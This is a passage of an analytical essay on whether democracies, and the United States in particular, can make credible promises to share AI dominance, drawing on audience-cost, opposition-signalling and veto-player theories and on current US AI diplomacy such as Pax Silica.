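# Do Democracies Make More Credible Promises to Share AI Dominance?

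## The promise to share AI dominance and why it is hard to believe

AI dominance is a lead in artificial intelligence large enough for one state to get its way against all others. Strategists also call it a decisive strategic advantage, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the state must be able to hold the position indefinitely. American companies build the strongest AI models, with Chinese companies some months behind, so most writers on the subject imagine the United States in the lead. Several writers propose that it should win AI dominance and then share what it gains.

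The proposal depends on other states believing the leader's promise to share AI dominance. Before any sharing happens, they have to make sacrifices by enforcing export controls, accepting safety rules and holding back their own AI programmes. They have little reason to do so unless they expect the leader to deliver. Political scientists have long studied whether democracies keep their word better than autocracies, mostly in the context of alliances, treaties and threats of war. A promise to share AI dominance is unusual because the leader has to keep it when nobody can force it to any more.

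Experts disagree about whether any state could achieve AI dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect AI systems to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until no rival can catch up, and the leader can build weapons that easily disarm everyone else. Adherents of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work that people now do without giving one state the means to prevail over the rest. The third camp expects humanity to lose control of the technology, which would leave nobody able to keep promises about it. Patell and Guest also doubt that a state could achieve dominance, because it would have to reduce the damage it expects from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at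 once. Even if they are right, the promise matters because a government that merely fears American dominance may race harder or strike first.

### Proposals to lead first and share later

In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. Washington would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the "peaceful benefits of superintelligence", and they would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. They would negotiate because they knew they could not win, but the same weakness would leave them with no way to enforce the deal.

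*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a group of states, modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, whose members would commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members. They could share the benefits through subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training or cash. Members in the Global South would have priority, and the states that stand to gain most from AI would be obliged to contribute. An international body would issue standards that would not directly bind anyone, and each state would write them into its own law. Inspectors and fellow members would check compliance, and a state that failed to comply could lose access to AI chips and software.

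That last penalty works well against countries that need American chips but less well against the United States, which supplies them. But the United States also depends on other countries. A Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and a Dutch firm, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print them, so allies have some leverage over the United States until it can replace them. O'Keefe wants procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but when he discusses cheating on the benefits, he worries about recipients who leave the agreement and keep the shared computers and models.

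Other advocates propose sharing AI benefits in exchange for concessions, an approach called strategic benefit-sharing. Washington might give an ally supervised access to unreleased models in return for help with export controls, or give a rival defensive tools in return for halting its riskiest projects. Depending on the bargain, the legal form could range from a phased exchange of small, reversible steps to a ratified treaty. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) lists three things that could be traded: the resources that go into AI (computing power, data, talent), access to finished systems, and a share of the proceeds.

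A leader in AI can promise to share benefits or power. Benefit-sharing gives others income, goods or access that come from AI without much altering the balance of power between giver and recipient. Examples are cash and use of a model over the internet, which the provider can cut off at any time. Power-sharing gives others AI capabilities or control rights that do alter that balance, such as the full parameters of a leading model or a veto over how the leader deploys it. The distinction is not sharp, since a very large and irrevocable income is a kind of power, but it affects whether a rival can believe the promise. A rival that gives up its own AI programme in exchange for benefits can lose both. If it holds real power, it has a way to respond when the benefits stop.

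*2028* (2026), published by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes an American lead in AI but includes no promise to share it. In the better of its two scenarios, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead, American AI has become "the backbone of the global economy", and Washington has leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. American firms export hardware and models to partner countries, while Beijing gets talks on safety. The company describes the lead as a precondition for democracies to obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Nobody in this scenario has a duty to share, so a poorer country would receive what it could pay for or what Washington chose to promote.

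In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) tries to rely on promises as little as possible. He would let foreigners, including rival governments, buy shares in the companies that develop human-level AI, up to perhaps a fifth for any one country. Ordinary property law would entitle them to profits and votes. The host government would pledge not to nationalise the firm or force foreigners to sell, and some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them as a last resort. The plan still depends on the promise not to expropriate, but recipients would own shares before anyone achieved dominance. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would own very little.

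### Believing a promise and keeping it

Credibility is how far others believe, in advance, that a promise will be kept, while reliability is how often promisers keep their promises. The two can differ, as they did in Europe in 1938 and 1939. At Munich in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, believed Hitler's assurance that he had no further territorial demands, but six months later German troops were in Prague. Britain then guaranteed Poland's independence. Hitler doubted that the British would fight for it and invaded. Britain declared war two days later, though it did little to help Poland. A state deciding whether to trust an offer to share AI needs to know how reliable such promises are, but it acts on how credible it finds the offer. The evidence on credibility and the evidence on reliability come from different kinds of study.

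In game theory, a credible commitment is a promise that others believe because keeping it will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, because a sincere leader may later face different incentives or leave office.

Democracy here means a political system with contested elections, a legislature and courts that the executive does not control, and a free press. Each of these might penalize a leader for breaking a promise. Whether they would do so for this promise may depend on the recipient, and the same offer may seem believable to Japan, worthless to China, and a means of control to Kenya. Democratic allies such as Japan or the Netherlands have similar institutions and, for now, control parts of the supply chain. China expects to be the target of American dominance and has the most to fear from a false assurance. Poorer states have little to bargain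 with. Dennis and colleagues note that some of these states want a say in how the technology develops as well as the income, and warn that a powerful state could use shared benefits to coerce the recipients.

### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use AI dominance to threaten their survival. They call this strategy restraint and identify two problems that make it hard.

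The power-shift problem is that the state making the promise later grows so strong that penalties that restrain it today no longer do. In a formal model of this problem, a leading state makes a promise, and a rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If the rival holds off, the leader gains dominance and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive leader gains *V* from exploiting its position and suffers a penalty *m* for breaking its word, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. A penalty of 10 is enough when *V* is 5, but not once AI has raised *V* to 500. A sacrifice made up front does not help either, because the leader bears it whichever way it later acts. If that sacrifice is of size *m*, the leader gets *V* − *m* from exploiting its position and −*m* from keeping its promise, so *m* does not affect the choice.

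Under the model's basic assumptions, an aggressive state and a restrained one make the same promise, since both want to avoid a war before they are dominant. The promise therefore doesn't help the rival tell which kind of state it faces, and only the size of the penalty for breaking the promise can reassure the rival.

The type-shift problem is that the promiser's leaders or aims can change after it makes the promise. Standard models of signalling between states leave this out, because they assume that each state has a fixed character, or "type", which others try to infer. Patell and Guest add that no official has ever held as much power as AI dominance would bring, so adversaries may assume the worst about how it would change whoever held it. Democracies replace their leaders on a schedule, so a later administration will often have to keep the promise. An autocrat may stay in power longer,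 but his or her aims could also change over that time.

The power shift affects promises of restraint and promises to share differently. Restraint requires a dominant state to leave others alone, while sharing requires it to keep giving year after year, so it can default simply by stopping. However, if AI brings the growth that its developers expect, generosity will become less of a burden, just as penalties will. A state ten times richer might fund a large foreign programme with a small share of its budget. That makes a promise to share benefits easier to keep than the model implies, provided that someone in power still wants to keep it. It doesn't make power-sharing any easier, because there the state has promised to share the advantage itself.

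Patell and Guest think audience costs, the penalties leaders face for saying one thing to foreign states and doing another, are probably too small to make a promise to share AI dominance credible on their own. They think it unclear whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the breach seemed to benefit the United States. Foreign states may not be a stronger check, because they hold one another to account when they expect to deal with one another again, and a dominant state could stop caring about that. The dominant state would still lose something by breaking its promise, since a country that rules by fear gives up the chance to lead by prosperity. This argument is theoretical and about a situation that has never occurred. It also concerns only adversaries, and American voters might feel differently about breaking a promise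 to an ally such as Japan.

Patell and Guest suggest ways to discourage the United States from breaking such a promise, some of which rely on democratic institutions. Congress could require the president to consult it before any first strike. It could also narrow the exceptions that allow a president to tell only eight congressional leaders about a covert operation. Such laws would be hard to draft. A 2014 war-powers bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, but an attack with AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Their stronger proposals don't depend on voters. For instance, the United States could house a large stock of its AI chips in a country beyond its control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely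 to agree to anything like this today, and they admit that a dominant state might take back its collateral by force.

They are more hopeful about less extreme cases. Their most pessimistic conclusions apply to a rival that is certain the United States will become dominant and will abuse its position. Most governments are sure of neither, and partial reassurance may be enough to keep them from starting a preventive war.

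### What Washington offers now

The United States offers access to American AI to countries that align with it, but no American government has promised to share AI dominance as such. The main vehicle for this offer is Pax Silica, a group that the Trump administration launched in 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and AI models. By June 2026 it had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The European Commission announced the EU's signature that month in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

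The *Pax Silica Declaration* states that its signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, from chips to software. It sets no quantities, dates or prices, and provides no remedy for a partner that receives nothing. The signatories also make the promise jointly, so it does not single out the United States as responsible for keeping it. In March, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observed that the offer did not yet come with licensing terms. They compared it with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that rationed exports of advanced chips by country and that the Trump administration withdrew in May 2025. Foreign buyers thus saw American policy on access reverse within months of a change of president, this time towards more generous language.

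On the sidelines of the June 2026 summit, 35 economies signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, often called the AI Opportunity Statement. The signatories use the phrases "we plan", "we seek" and "we aspire" to describe how they intend to work together so that industry can expand access to computing power and build data centres, but none of them takes on a duty. The U.S. Department of State's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), issued in January on a partnership in AI research, explicitly states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations and commits nobody to spend money.

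The administration also does not want an international body to bind it. In February 2026 the United States and China were among 86 countries that endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in favour of sharing AI's benefits with all humanity, but it contained no concrete commitments (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). At the same summit the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, offered allies American technology and rejected global governance of AI (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In June a State Department official described talks with allies about particular harms, but the administration still opposed any framework from international governing bodies (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026).

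Most binding American rules on AI restrict access to it. Export controls on advanced chips, for example, carry criminal penalties. A partner country therefore has a non-binding assurance of supply from a government that keeps the legal power to refuse it.

Washington may also be about to ask for more in return. In August 2026 Reuters described a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories, in a report that The Jerusalem Post ran as *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*. The draft says they cannot belong to both the American coalition and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. That phrase fits the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China's president, Xi Jinping, launched in July. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both. The department would not comment, and Reuters could not determine when officials meant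 to send the letter or whether they would change it. The draft tells the partners that signing the Pax Silica Declaration is "a commitment", though the declaration commits the United States only to endeavour.

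## Theory: voters and opposition parties as guarantors of a promise

Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs could make a dominant state keep its promise. Yet political scientists have expected democracies to be more believable than autocracies mainly because of those costs, along with a related argument about opposition parties. Both arguments began as explanations of why some threats work in a crisis. A promise to share AI dominance would require the same voters and parties to defend payments to foreigners, possibly for decades.

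### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

Because war is costly, a leader may threaten it without being willing to fight, hoping the rival will give way, and back down if it does not. The rival knows this and discounts the threat. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models how a leader could overcome this problem by making the threat in public.

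In the model, two states want the same prize. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate. An attack means war, which leaves both worse off than if they had never quarrelled. If one state backs down, the other takes the prize, and the leader who backed down suffers a penalty at home that grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Each state knows how much it would lose in a war but can only guess how much the other would lose.

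Suppose a democratic leader and an autocrat dispute a prize worth 10, and each would lose 20 in a war. Both know all the numbers, which are invented. The audience cost of backing down rises by 4 a week for the democrat and by 2 for the autocrat. After five weeks the democrat would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on will fight. The autocrat would lose only 10 by backing down, and so would back down. The autocrat foresees this and gives way on the first day, before any audience cost has built up. The democrat wins without a fight because voters punish backing down more harshly than the autocrat's audience does.

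When neither side in a crisis knows how much harm a war would do to the other, each learns from how long the other holds out. Leaders who are bluffing back down as retreat becomes more politically damaging, so a leader who is still making public threats after several weeks probably means them. Fearon finds that once a crisis has begun, observable differences in military strength, or in how much each side wants what is in dispute, have no direct effect on who backs down. He finds that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to do so. He expected democracies to have the stronger audiences because voters can easily remove a leader at an election. If he is right, democracies can make their intentions clearer than autocracies can, and two democracies may have less reason to fear each other.

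In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) calls this method tying hands and distinguishes it from sinking costs, as when a government pays to mobilise troops. He writes of a "threat or commitment", so the idea covers promises in principle. A promise to share AI dominance has to rely on tying hands, because sinking costs up front cannot solve the power-shift problem.

Harsher voters do not always help. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, keeps most of Fearon's game but assumes that some leaders are stubborn and never back down, while the others can pretend to be stubborn. In equilibrium, the pretender with the weaker audience gives up at a faster rate. So if that state is still holding out after a month, the rival has more reason to think that the state's leader really is stubborn. The state with the weaker audience can do better than its rival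 when the prize is small compared with the cost of war, or when stubborn leaders are common.

Özyurt also points out that leaders tie their hands selectively. President George H. W. Bush explicitly threatened Iraq over Kuwait in 1990 but kept his policy on Bosnia vague. Washington's current AI offers are closer to the Bosnia policy. A signatory that only promises to "endeavor to provide access" has hardly tied its hands, because its voters have nothing definite to hold it to.

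### What an opposition party adds

In Fearon's model, a single actor speaks for each state. Schultz's *Domestic Opposition and Signaling in International Crises* adds an opposition party that competes with the government for votes. Each publicly declares whether it supports using force, and the rival state uses both declarations to revise its beliefs before it responds.

The opposition's statements are informative because it wants to win the next election. If a war looks unpopular or likely to go badly, the opposition gains by speaking against it, and the rival country learns that the government may not carry out its threat. If the stakes seem to justify the war, the opposition gains by supporting the government and sharing the credit. This support makes the threat more credible because the opposition has little reason to help its opponents bluff, while the support a dictator compels does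 not provide the same evidence.

In *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, Schultz looked for these effects in about 1,800 crises between 1816 and 1984. He estimates that a change to democracy makes a state between a third and a half less likely to start a crisis by threatening force, which fits the idea that governments avoid bluffs opposition parties could expose. When a democracy did start a crisis, the target responded with military action roughly 30 percent less often. He also examined 56 attempts to deter an attack on a smaller state and found that democracies generally did better, especially when all the major opposition parties backed the threat.

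Foreign governments pay attention to the opposition. Schultz examines four British crises, from the one that led to the Boer War in 1899 to the dispute over Rhodesian independence in 1965. In each, ministers believed that opposition at home would make it hard to threaten credibly. During the Suez crisis of 1956, a member of the House of Lords complained that Cairo Radio had relayed nearly every speech by the Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, and none by the prime minister, Anthony Eden.

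Democratic institutions could also affect a crisis by constraining leaders. Kant argued that citizens who pay for wars will be cautious about starting them if they have a say. Later writers added that a democratic leader who fights a war with heavy losses risks losing office. This account and Schultz's both imply that democracies are careful about war, so counting wars cannot show which is right. Schultz (1999), in *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?*, showed that the two accounts make different predictions about threats. A state threatened by a democracy should doubt the threat and resist more often if democratic institutions mainly constrain leaders, but take it seriously and resist less often if those institutions mainly reveal leaders' intentions.

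In disputes from 1816 to 1980, targets resisted threats from democracies less than threats from other states. The difference was as large as that between threats from minor and major powers. Schultz used a partial test to tentatively rule out the possibility that democracies simply picked targets that would not resist. He concluded that the result should raise confidence in the information account but does not settle the matter.

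That result does not apply directly to promises, because a leader who would lose much support at home by starting a war is less credible when threatening one but more credible when promising not to start one. This could reasonably reassure China somewhat today, when a war with China would badly hurt American voters. It could reassure China much less once the United States was able to attack with few losses, since voters would no longer have the same reason to object.

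Having to answer to voters makes it harder for a democracy to share benefits with other countries. Kant argued that citizens resist wars because they would have to pay for them, and they would also have to pay for benefits sent abroad. An autocrat who does not answer to taxpayers can share more freely, but can also stop sharing more easily.

### From threats to promises

Little of this theory was written with promises in mind. Levy, McKoy and colleagues wrote in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015) that scholars had paid much attention to the credibility of threats and almost none to that of promises. They follow a common definition of a threat as a conditional offer to make the other side worse off, and a promise as a conditional offer to make it better off.

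When a threat succeeds, the target gives way and the leader never has to fight, but when a promise succeeds, the leader has to keep it. If other states accept American safety rules in return for a share of AI income, the United States then owes them that share. The voters and parties who are supposed to prevent default have to be ready to act every time a payment falls due.

Voters can enforce a promise only if they notice when it is broken. When a president threatens war and then does nothing, the failure is public and easy to date. But a government can break a promise to share AI less visibly, by delaying licences, supplying older models or letting a fund run down, and the people who go without live in other countries. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models how citizens learn whether a policy is good from the leader and the opposition, who have their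 own motives for speaking, or from the media, whose reports are noisy and possibly biased. Recipients could complain in the American press, and published quantities and dates would let them show what was promised. Otherwise, voters would have to judge between two accounts of what "access" meant.

Voters must also mind when a leader breaks a promise, and the theory had not fully explained why they would, even for threats. In a footnote to his 1999 article, Schultz asks why voters would punish a leader for being caught bluffing, since any poker player knows that bluffing is sometimes the right move. Writers on audience costs have suggested three motives for punishing him, and each has a different weight when the promise is to share AI.

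First, voters may punish a leader who damages the country's reputation, because the country will need that reputation in later negotiations. This motive would fade as the country became dominant and had less need to negotiate. The power-shift problem therefore weakens the domestic penalty as well as the foreign one.

Voters might also punish a broken promise because it makes the leader look incompetent. A leader who threatens war and then backs away seems to have misjudged the situation. But a leader who won other states' cooperation and then kept the proceeds at home might look shrewd. Slantchev links audience costs to citizens' power to punish a policy they would reject if they knew what the leader knows. If fully informed voters would be glad of the money, better information would not protect the promise.

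The remaining motive is national honour, which Fearon assumed that voters value. This motive could survive a state's dominance, because people can be ashamed of a broken promise even when nobody can retaliate. Survey experiments could test how many voters feel this about promises to foreigners, and how strongly. Levy and colleagues found that a hypothetical president lost support for going to war after promising to stay out, though less than for failing to carry out a threat. This is some evidence that voters value consistency. However, the promise in their experiment offered no reward to anyone, and it was addressed to the American public at least as much as to a foreign state.

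Voters who object to a broken promise must also be able to punish the person responsible. A second-term US president cannot be re-elected, although the president's party can still lose the next election. A change of leader is a bigger problem. Audience costs fall on leaders who say one thing and do another, so a successor who campaigned against sharing can stop the payments without being inconsistent. Voters who value consistency might even punish that successor for continuing to pay. Elections must also be fair enough for a government to lose them, which is not guaranteed.

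Finally, the opposition must benefit from objecting. A party can easily make the case that the government is giving away too much, but to accuse it of giving too little, the party needs voters who care about the recipients or who lose business when deliveries stop, such as the staff of firms that build data centres abroad. Opposition parties could find more of these voters if the promise went to close allies or large trading partners than if it went to China.

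The opposition may also fail to reveal, before any default, that the promise is insincere. In Schultz's theory, an opposition party makes a threat more credible because it would rather expose a bluff than join in one. With AI, both parties might want foreigners to believe the promise whether or not they meant to keep it, since a believed promise could prevent a war and secure foreign help with export controls. A politician who told Beijing that the offer was insincere would invite the attack the offer was meant to prevent. Support from both parties would therefore be weaker evidence of sincerity than it is in a crisis.

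The opposition's support for the promise has some value because the opposition may be the next government. If its leaders publicly endorse the promise and their voters agree, foreign states learn that a change of administration is less likely to end it. This partly solves the type-shift problem. An autocracy has trouble doing the same because the ruler's possible successors can seldom speak publicly. An opposition that vows to cancel the programme warns recipients not to rely on it. Recipients may prefer an honest warning to a unanimous promise, but the warning makes the democracy's promise less credible.

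An opposition with enough power can limit a government's choices directly. *Opposition Politics and International Crises* (Shea, Teo and Levy, 2014) drops the assumption that an opposition can only send signals, and illustrates this direct influence with the Quasi-War, the undeclared naval conflict between the United States and France that began in 1798. An opposition in Congress could likewise obstruct a president who wanted to exploit AI dominance. It could also refuse to fund the sharing that a president had promised, leaving the recipients without it even though the president had made the promise sincerely.

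### Weighing the penalty against the temptation

A simple calculation shows how large the domestic penalty would have to be. Suppose that a leader keeps a promise if

*p* × *d* × *V* ≥ *G*

where *p* is the chance that voters blame the leader for breaking it, *d* is the resulting fall in the leader's odds of re-election, *V* is what holding office is worth to the leader, and *G* is what the leader gains by breaking the promise. (In the earlier example of a power shift, *V* stood for the gain from exploitation.)

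As an illustration, if *p* is 0.5, *d* is 0.2 and *V* is 100, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100, or 10. That deters a leader who would gain 5 by breaking the promise, but not one who would gain 50. Better journalism could raise *p* and angrier voters could raise *d*, but neither can go above 1, so the penalty can never exceed *V*. Even a leader who was certain to be blamed and certain to lose would still break the promise for a gain of 500. *d* could even be negative if the government became more popular by spending the withheld money on its own voters.

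Losing an election is a weaker deterrent to breaking a promise to share AI dominance once the long-term gains are counted. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) extends Fearon's approach to a series of disputes, in which a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. The same reasoning applies to a broken promise, because a leader can lose a given election only once, while AI dominance would keep bringing benefits if it lasts, as its name implies.

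There are two good replies to this pessimistic arithmetic. First, leaders do not keep the whole national gain. If breaking the promise brings the country 5,000 and the leader values only a five-hundredth of that, through popularity or a place in history, then *G* is 10 and the penalty of 10 is just enough to deter the leader. This favours democracies, since an autocrat who controls the treasury can keep a larger part of the gain. Second, the value of office may rise with the country's power. If dominance made the presidency worth 1,000 instead of 100, the same voters would impose a penalty of 100, and a gain of 50 would no longer tempt the leader. But a leader with so much to lose also has a stronger motive to interfere with the election, which would reduce *d*.

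The other reply is that growth makes generosity less of a burden, though this is truer of some promises than of others. Economists often represent the falling value of extra wealth with logarithmic utility, under which a rise from 100 to 200 adds as much to well-being as one from 1,000 to 2,000. Giving away an amount *T* out of wealth *W* then lowers well-being by ln(*W*) − ln(*W* − *T*). The table compares giving a fixed sum of 10 with giving a fixed tenth of wealth, again with invented numbers.

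| Wealth of the promiser | Cost in well-being of giving a fixed 10 | Cost in well-being of giving a fixed 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.105 |

The fixed sum becomes about ten times easier to give each time wealth rises tenfold, while the fixed share never gets easier. If the political penalty for default stays at 0.05 on the same scale, the leader will default on the fixed sum when the country's wealth is 100 but pay it once wealth passes about 205. The leader will default on a promise of 10 percent at every level of wealth, because the loss from keeping it is always 0.105, which exceeds the penalty. The largest share the leader would still give is about 4.9 percent.

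So the promises that growth makes believable are also those that share the least. A fixed transfer of 10 is a tenth of the country's wealth at the start but only a thousandth once wealth reaches 10,000. A poor state with wealth of 10 might gladly accept it, since it would double its wealth, but a government that had given up its own AI programme for a share in the future would have less reason to be satisfied. The result also depends on the logarithm, because if extra wealth loses its appeal faster than that, even a fixed percentage becomes easier to give as the country grows. None of this makes a promise to share power easier to keep.

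### Autocrats who answer to somebody

Many autocrats can be punished at home for breaking their word, although the case for democracy assumes they cannot. In October 1964 senior Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev after securing the support of the secret police. Argentina's ruling junta replaced its president three times between 1976 and 1983. Such officials form a small audience, but they can impose a heavy penalty on a leader who embarrasses the state.

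An autocrat's audience can make a threat credible only if three conditions hold. Members of the elite must be able to act together against the leader, which is hard if the leader controls the secret police and decides who gets high office. They must think backing down from a threat is worse than never making one. And foreigners must be able to see that the leader could fall. Single-party states and military juntas often meet these conditions, but personalist dictatorships such as Stalin's Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's Iraq, where one person controls both the police and appointments, do not.

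Dividing autocracies in this way changes Schultz's result. In military disputes from 1946 to 1999, states threatened by an established democracy responded with force in an estimated 27 percent of cases, after controlling for factors such as relative power, distance and the issue in dispute. The figure was about the same for single-party states, but 48 percent for personalist dictatorships and 44 percent for democracies less than three years old. The estimates are imprecise, and the one for military regimes, 37 percent, is not statistically distinguishable from the one for established democracies. Still, the democratic advantage comes largely from comparing democracies with dictators whom nobody can remove, and it does not extend to new democracies.

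China is formally a single-party state, but in practice its classification depends on whether the party's leaders could still remove Xi Jinping. Xi has held the top post since 2012 and has dismissed many senior officials and generals. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency. A foreign government that sees no sign of a rival to Xi has little reason to think he would lose his job for breaking a promise. It might have judged differently under his predecessor, Hu Jintao, who shared more power with colleagues and left after two terms.

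Even an elite that can remove its leader may not want to defend a promise to share, because its members could take the withheld money themselves. If a leader keeps back 1,000 and divides it among a ruling group of 25, each receives 40, which may be worth more to them than the country's reputation. A democratic leader cannot give each of tens of millions of voters as much, although lower taxes or higher pensions could also make voters more willing to accept a broken promise. The elite is more likely than ordinary voters to notice a broken promise, because it has more reason to follow foreign policy closely, but its members also have more to gain from one.

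Democracies also have trouble meeting the requirement that foreigners can see the danger to the leader. Outsiders doubt threats from a new democracy partly because they cannot tell whether its rules will hold when someone powerful wants to ignore them. The United States has held elections for more than two centuries, but never while its government had the means to dominate every other state, so foreign governments would have to guess how much of that record still applied.

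## Theory: constitutions, legislatures and lasting bargains

Even if few voters would punish a leader for cutting off foreign recipients, laws and procedures might make it hard to do. The political scientist Charles Lipson used this idea in *Reliable Partners* (2003) to explain why democracies almost never fight each other. He thinks constitutional democracies have a "contracting advantage", meaning they can settle disputes with lasting agreements because each side is confident that the other will keep its word.

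### Why democratic bargains last

Democracies debate foreign policy in public, so their leaders cannot easily bluff, deceive or prepare a surprise attack. Lipson accepts that this openness weakens them in negotiations, but it also lets partners see what they are signing. If a democracy later considers breaking the agreement, the debate at home gives its partners notice and a chance to protect themselves.

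Openness would help less with AI, where companies and governments do much of the important work in secret. The US defence secretary can waive normal reporting on the most sensitive weapons programmes and tell only a few senior members and staff of congressional committees. Patell and Guest suggest forbidding such waivers for weapons that come from AI. Advance warning also helps only a partner that can act on it. Japan makes equipment that chip factories need, so today it could respond to a hostile debate in Congress by threatening to withhold that equipment. Once the United States was dominant, Japan might see a default coming a year ahead and be unable to respond.

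Constitutions make agreements harder to undo, because a leader who wants to renege has to get past legal rules and independent officials. But a president can sometimes read a rule narrowly instead of breaking it. American law requires a president to end hostilities within 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air strikes in Libya past that limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities". Amadori and colleagues think that any group in control of a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to escape political checks altogether, and the constitution would then protect foreign recipients no better than citizens.

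Lipson also relies on voters to punish leaders who abandon public commitments. As discussed earlier, this audience-cost argument is weak when the promise benefits foreigners.

His argument about succession is more useful here, because a promise to share AI dominance has to outlast the people who make it. When an autocrat dies or falls, foreigners may not know who will take over or whether the new ruler will feel bound by the old one's agreements. A democracy changes leaders by known rules, and the new government inherits the old one's laws, treaties and civil servants. Agreements stay in force until somebody ends them, so default is a deliberate and visible act, though a new president can still choose it.

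### When the recipient is an autocracy

Lipson claims this advantage for democracies in their dealings with each other. Part of it should hold even when the recipient is an autocracy, because that part depends only on the promiser. Chinese officials can follow a debate in Congress as easily as Japanese officials can, and a new president inherits obligations to Beijing as well as to Tokyo.

An autocracy's own unreliability makes a democracy's promise to it less credible. In return for a share, Washington would probably ask China to limit its AI programme, but it would struggle to check whether a closed state was complying. It would therefore want inspections and the right to stop deliveries if it suspected cheating. Each of these conditions would give a later president a lawful excuse to stop sharing, and Beijing would know this when deciding how far to trust the promise. Congress might also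 refuse to approve the deal. American law has largely barred NASA from working directly with China since 2011, and legislators who would defend a promise to Japan might block one to China.

Weak democracies cannot count on the advantage either. In 1954 the CIA secretly helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government, with no public debate to warn it. Openness did little to protect Guatemala because the United States was much stronger and could act covertly. Most countries would be in a similar position relative to a state with AI dominance.

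### How many people must agree to stop

The political scientist Lisa Martin argues in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that when legislators take part in international agreements through regular procedures, other states have more reason to believe what the executive signs. She holds this even though a legislature that argues in public and can overrule its own negotiators seems to make a country's promises less certain. Her reasoning is that carrying out an agreement takes laws and money, which in a democracy the legislature usually has to approve. If it has already endorsed the agreement, a partner has less reason to fear that legislators will block it later.

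Some of Martin's evidence concerns food aid, an older way of sharing a rich country's surplus. She finds that American attempts to use food aid in ways that required a long-term commitment, to countries including Egypt and India, failed without support from Congress. She also finds that European countries that involve their parliaments early, such as Denmark, are better at implementing European agreements. In their review of the book, Alm and Burkhart admired the history of food aid but noted that Martin relied on other researchers' data and explained her statistics poorly. Food aid also costs the giver little, so it resembles benefit-sharing more than power-sharing.

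Political scientists call anyone who can block a change of policy a veto player. If a president can cancel a promise alone and has a 30 percent chance of wanting to in any year, the promise has about a 3 percent chance of surviving ten years. If the House and the Senate must also agree, and each independently has the same 30 percent chance of wanting to cancel, all three will agree in only 2.7 percent of years, and the promise has a 76 percent chance of surviving the decade. But requiring more approvals also makes promises rarer. If each of the three independently has an even chance of favouring the promise at the start, a president acting alone would make it half the time, while all three would agree to it only one time in eight.

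But the three do not decide independently, and when one party controls them all, they may behave almost like a single veto player. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, models a country divided between owners of land and owners of capital, and concludes that extra veto points make debts more credible only under some patterns of partisan interest. Adding veto players does not help if all of them would gain from default. Nobody in Congress represents the foreign recipients of an AI promise, so extra vetoes would protect them only if some members had their own reasons to keep the promise.

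Vetoes protect the policy that applies when the veto players cannot agree. Deadlock therefore helps the recipients if sharing continues until somebody repeals it, but stops the sharing if Congress has to vote the money each year. Suppose the president and each house independently have a 90 percent chance of supporting each year's payment. The chance of ten payments in a row would be 35 percent if only one of them had to agree, but 4 percent if all three did. A promise to share would be much safer if the Treasury made the payments without an annual vote, as it does for Social Security pensions.

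### Careful promises

Leaders who expect to suffer for breaking promises have a reason to promise less. *Careful Commitments* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2015) tests for this caution in 536 military alliances formed between 1815 and 2003. In 32 percent of them, the members promised only to consult each other in a crisis. Britain and France made such an agreement in 1912, which stated that neither was committed to fight. With other factors held at their averages, the predicted chance that an alliance required only consultation was 20 percent if none of its founders were democracies, 35 percent if half were, and 55 percent if all were.

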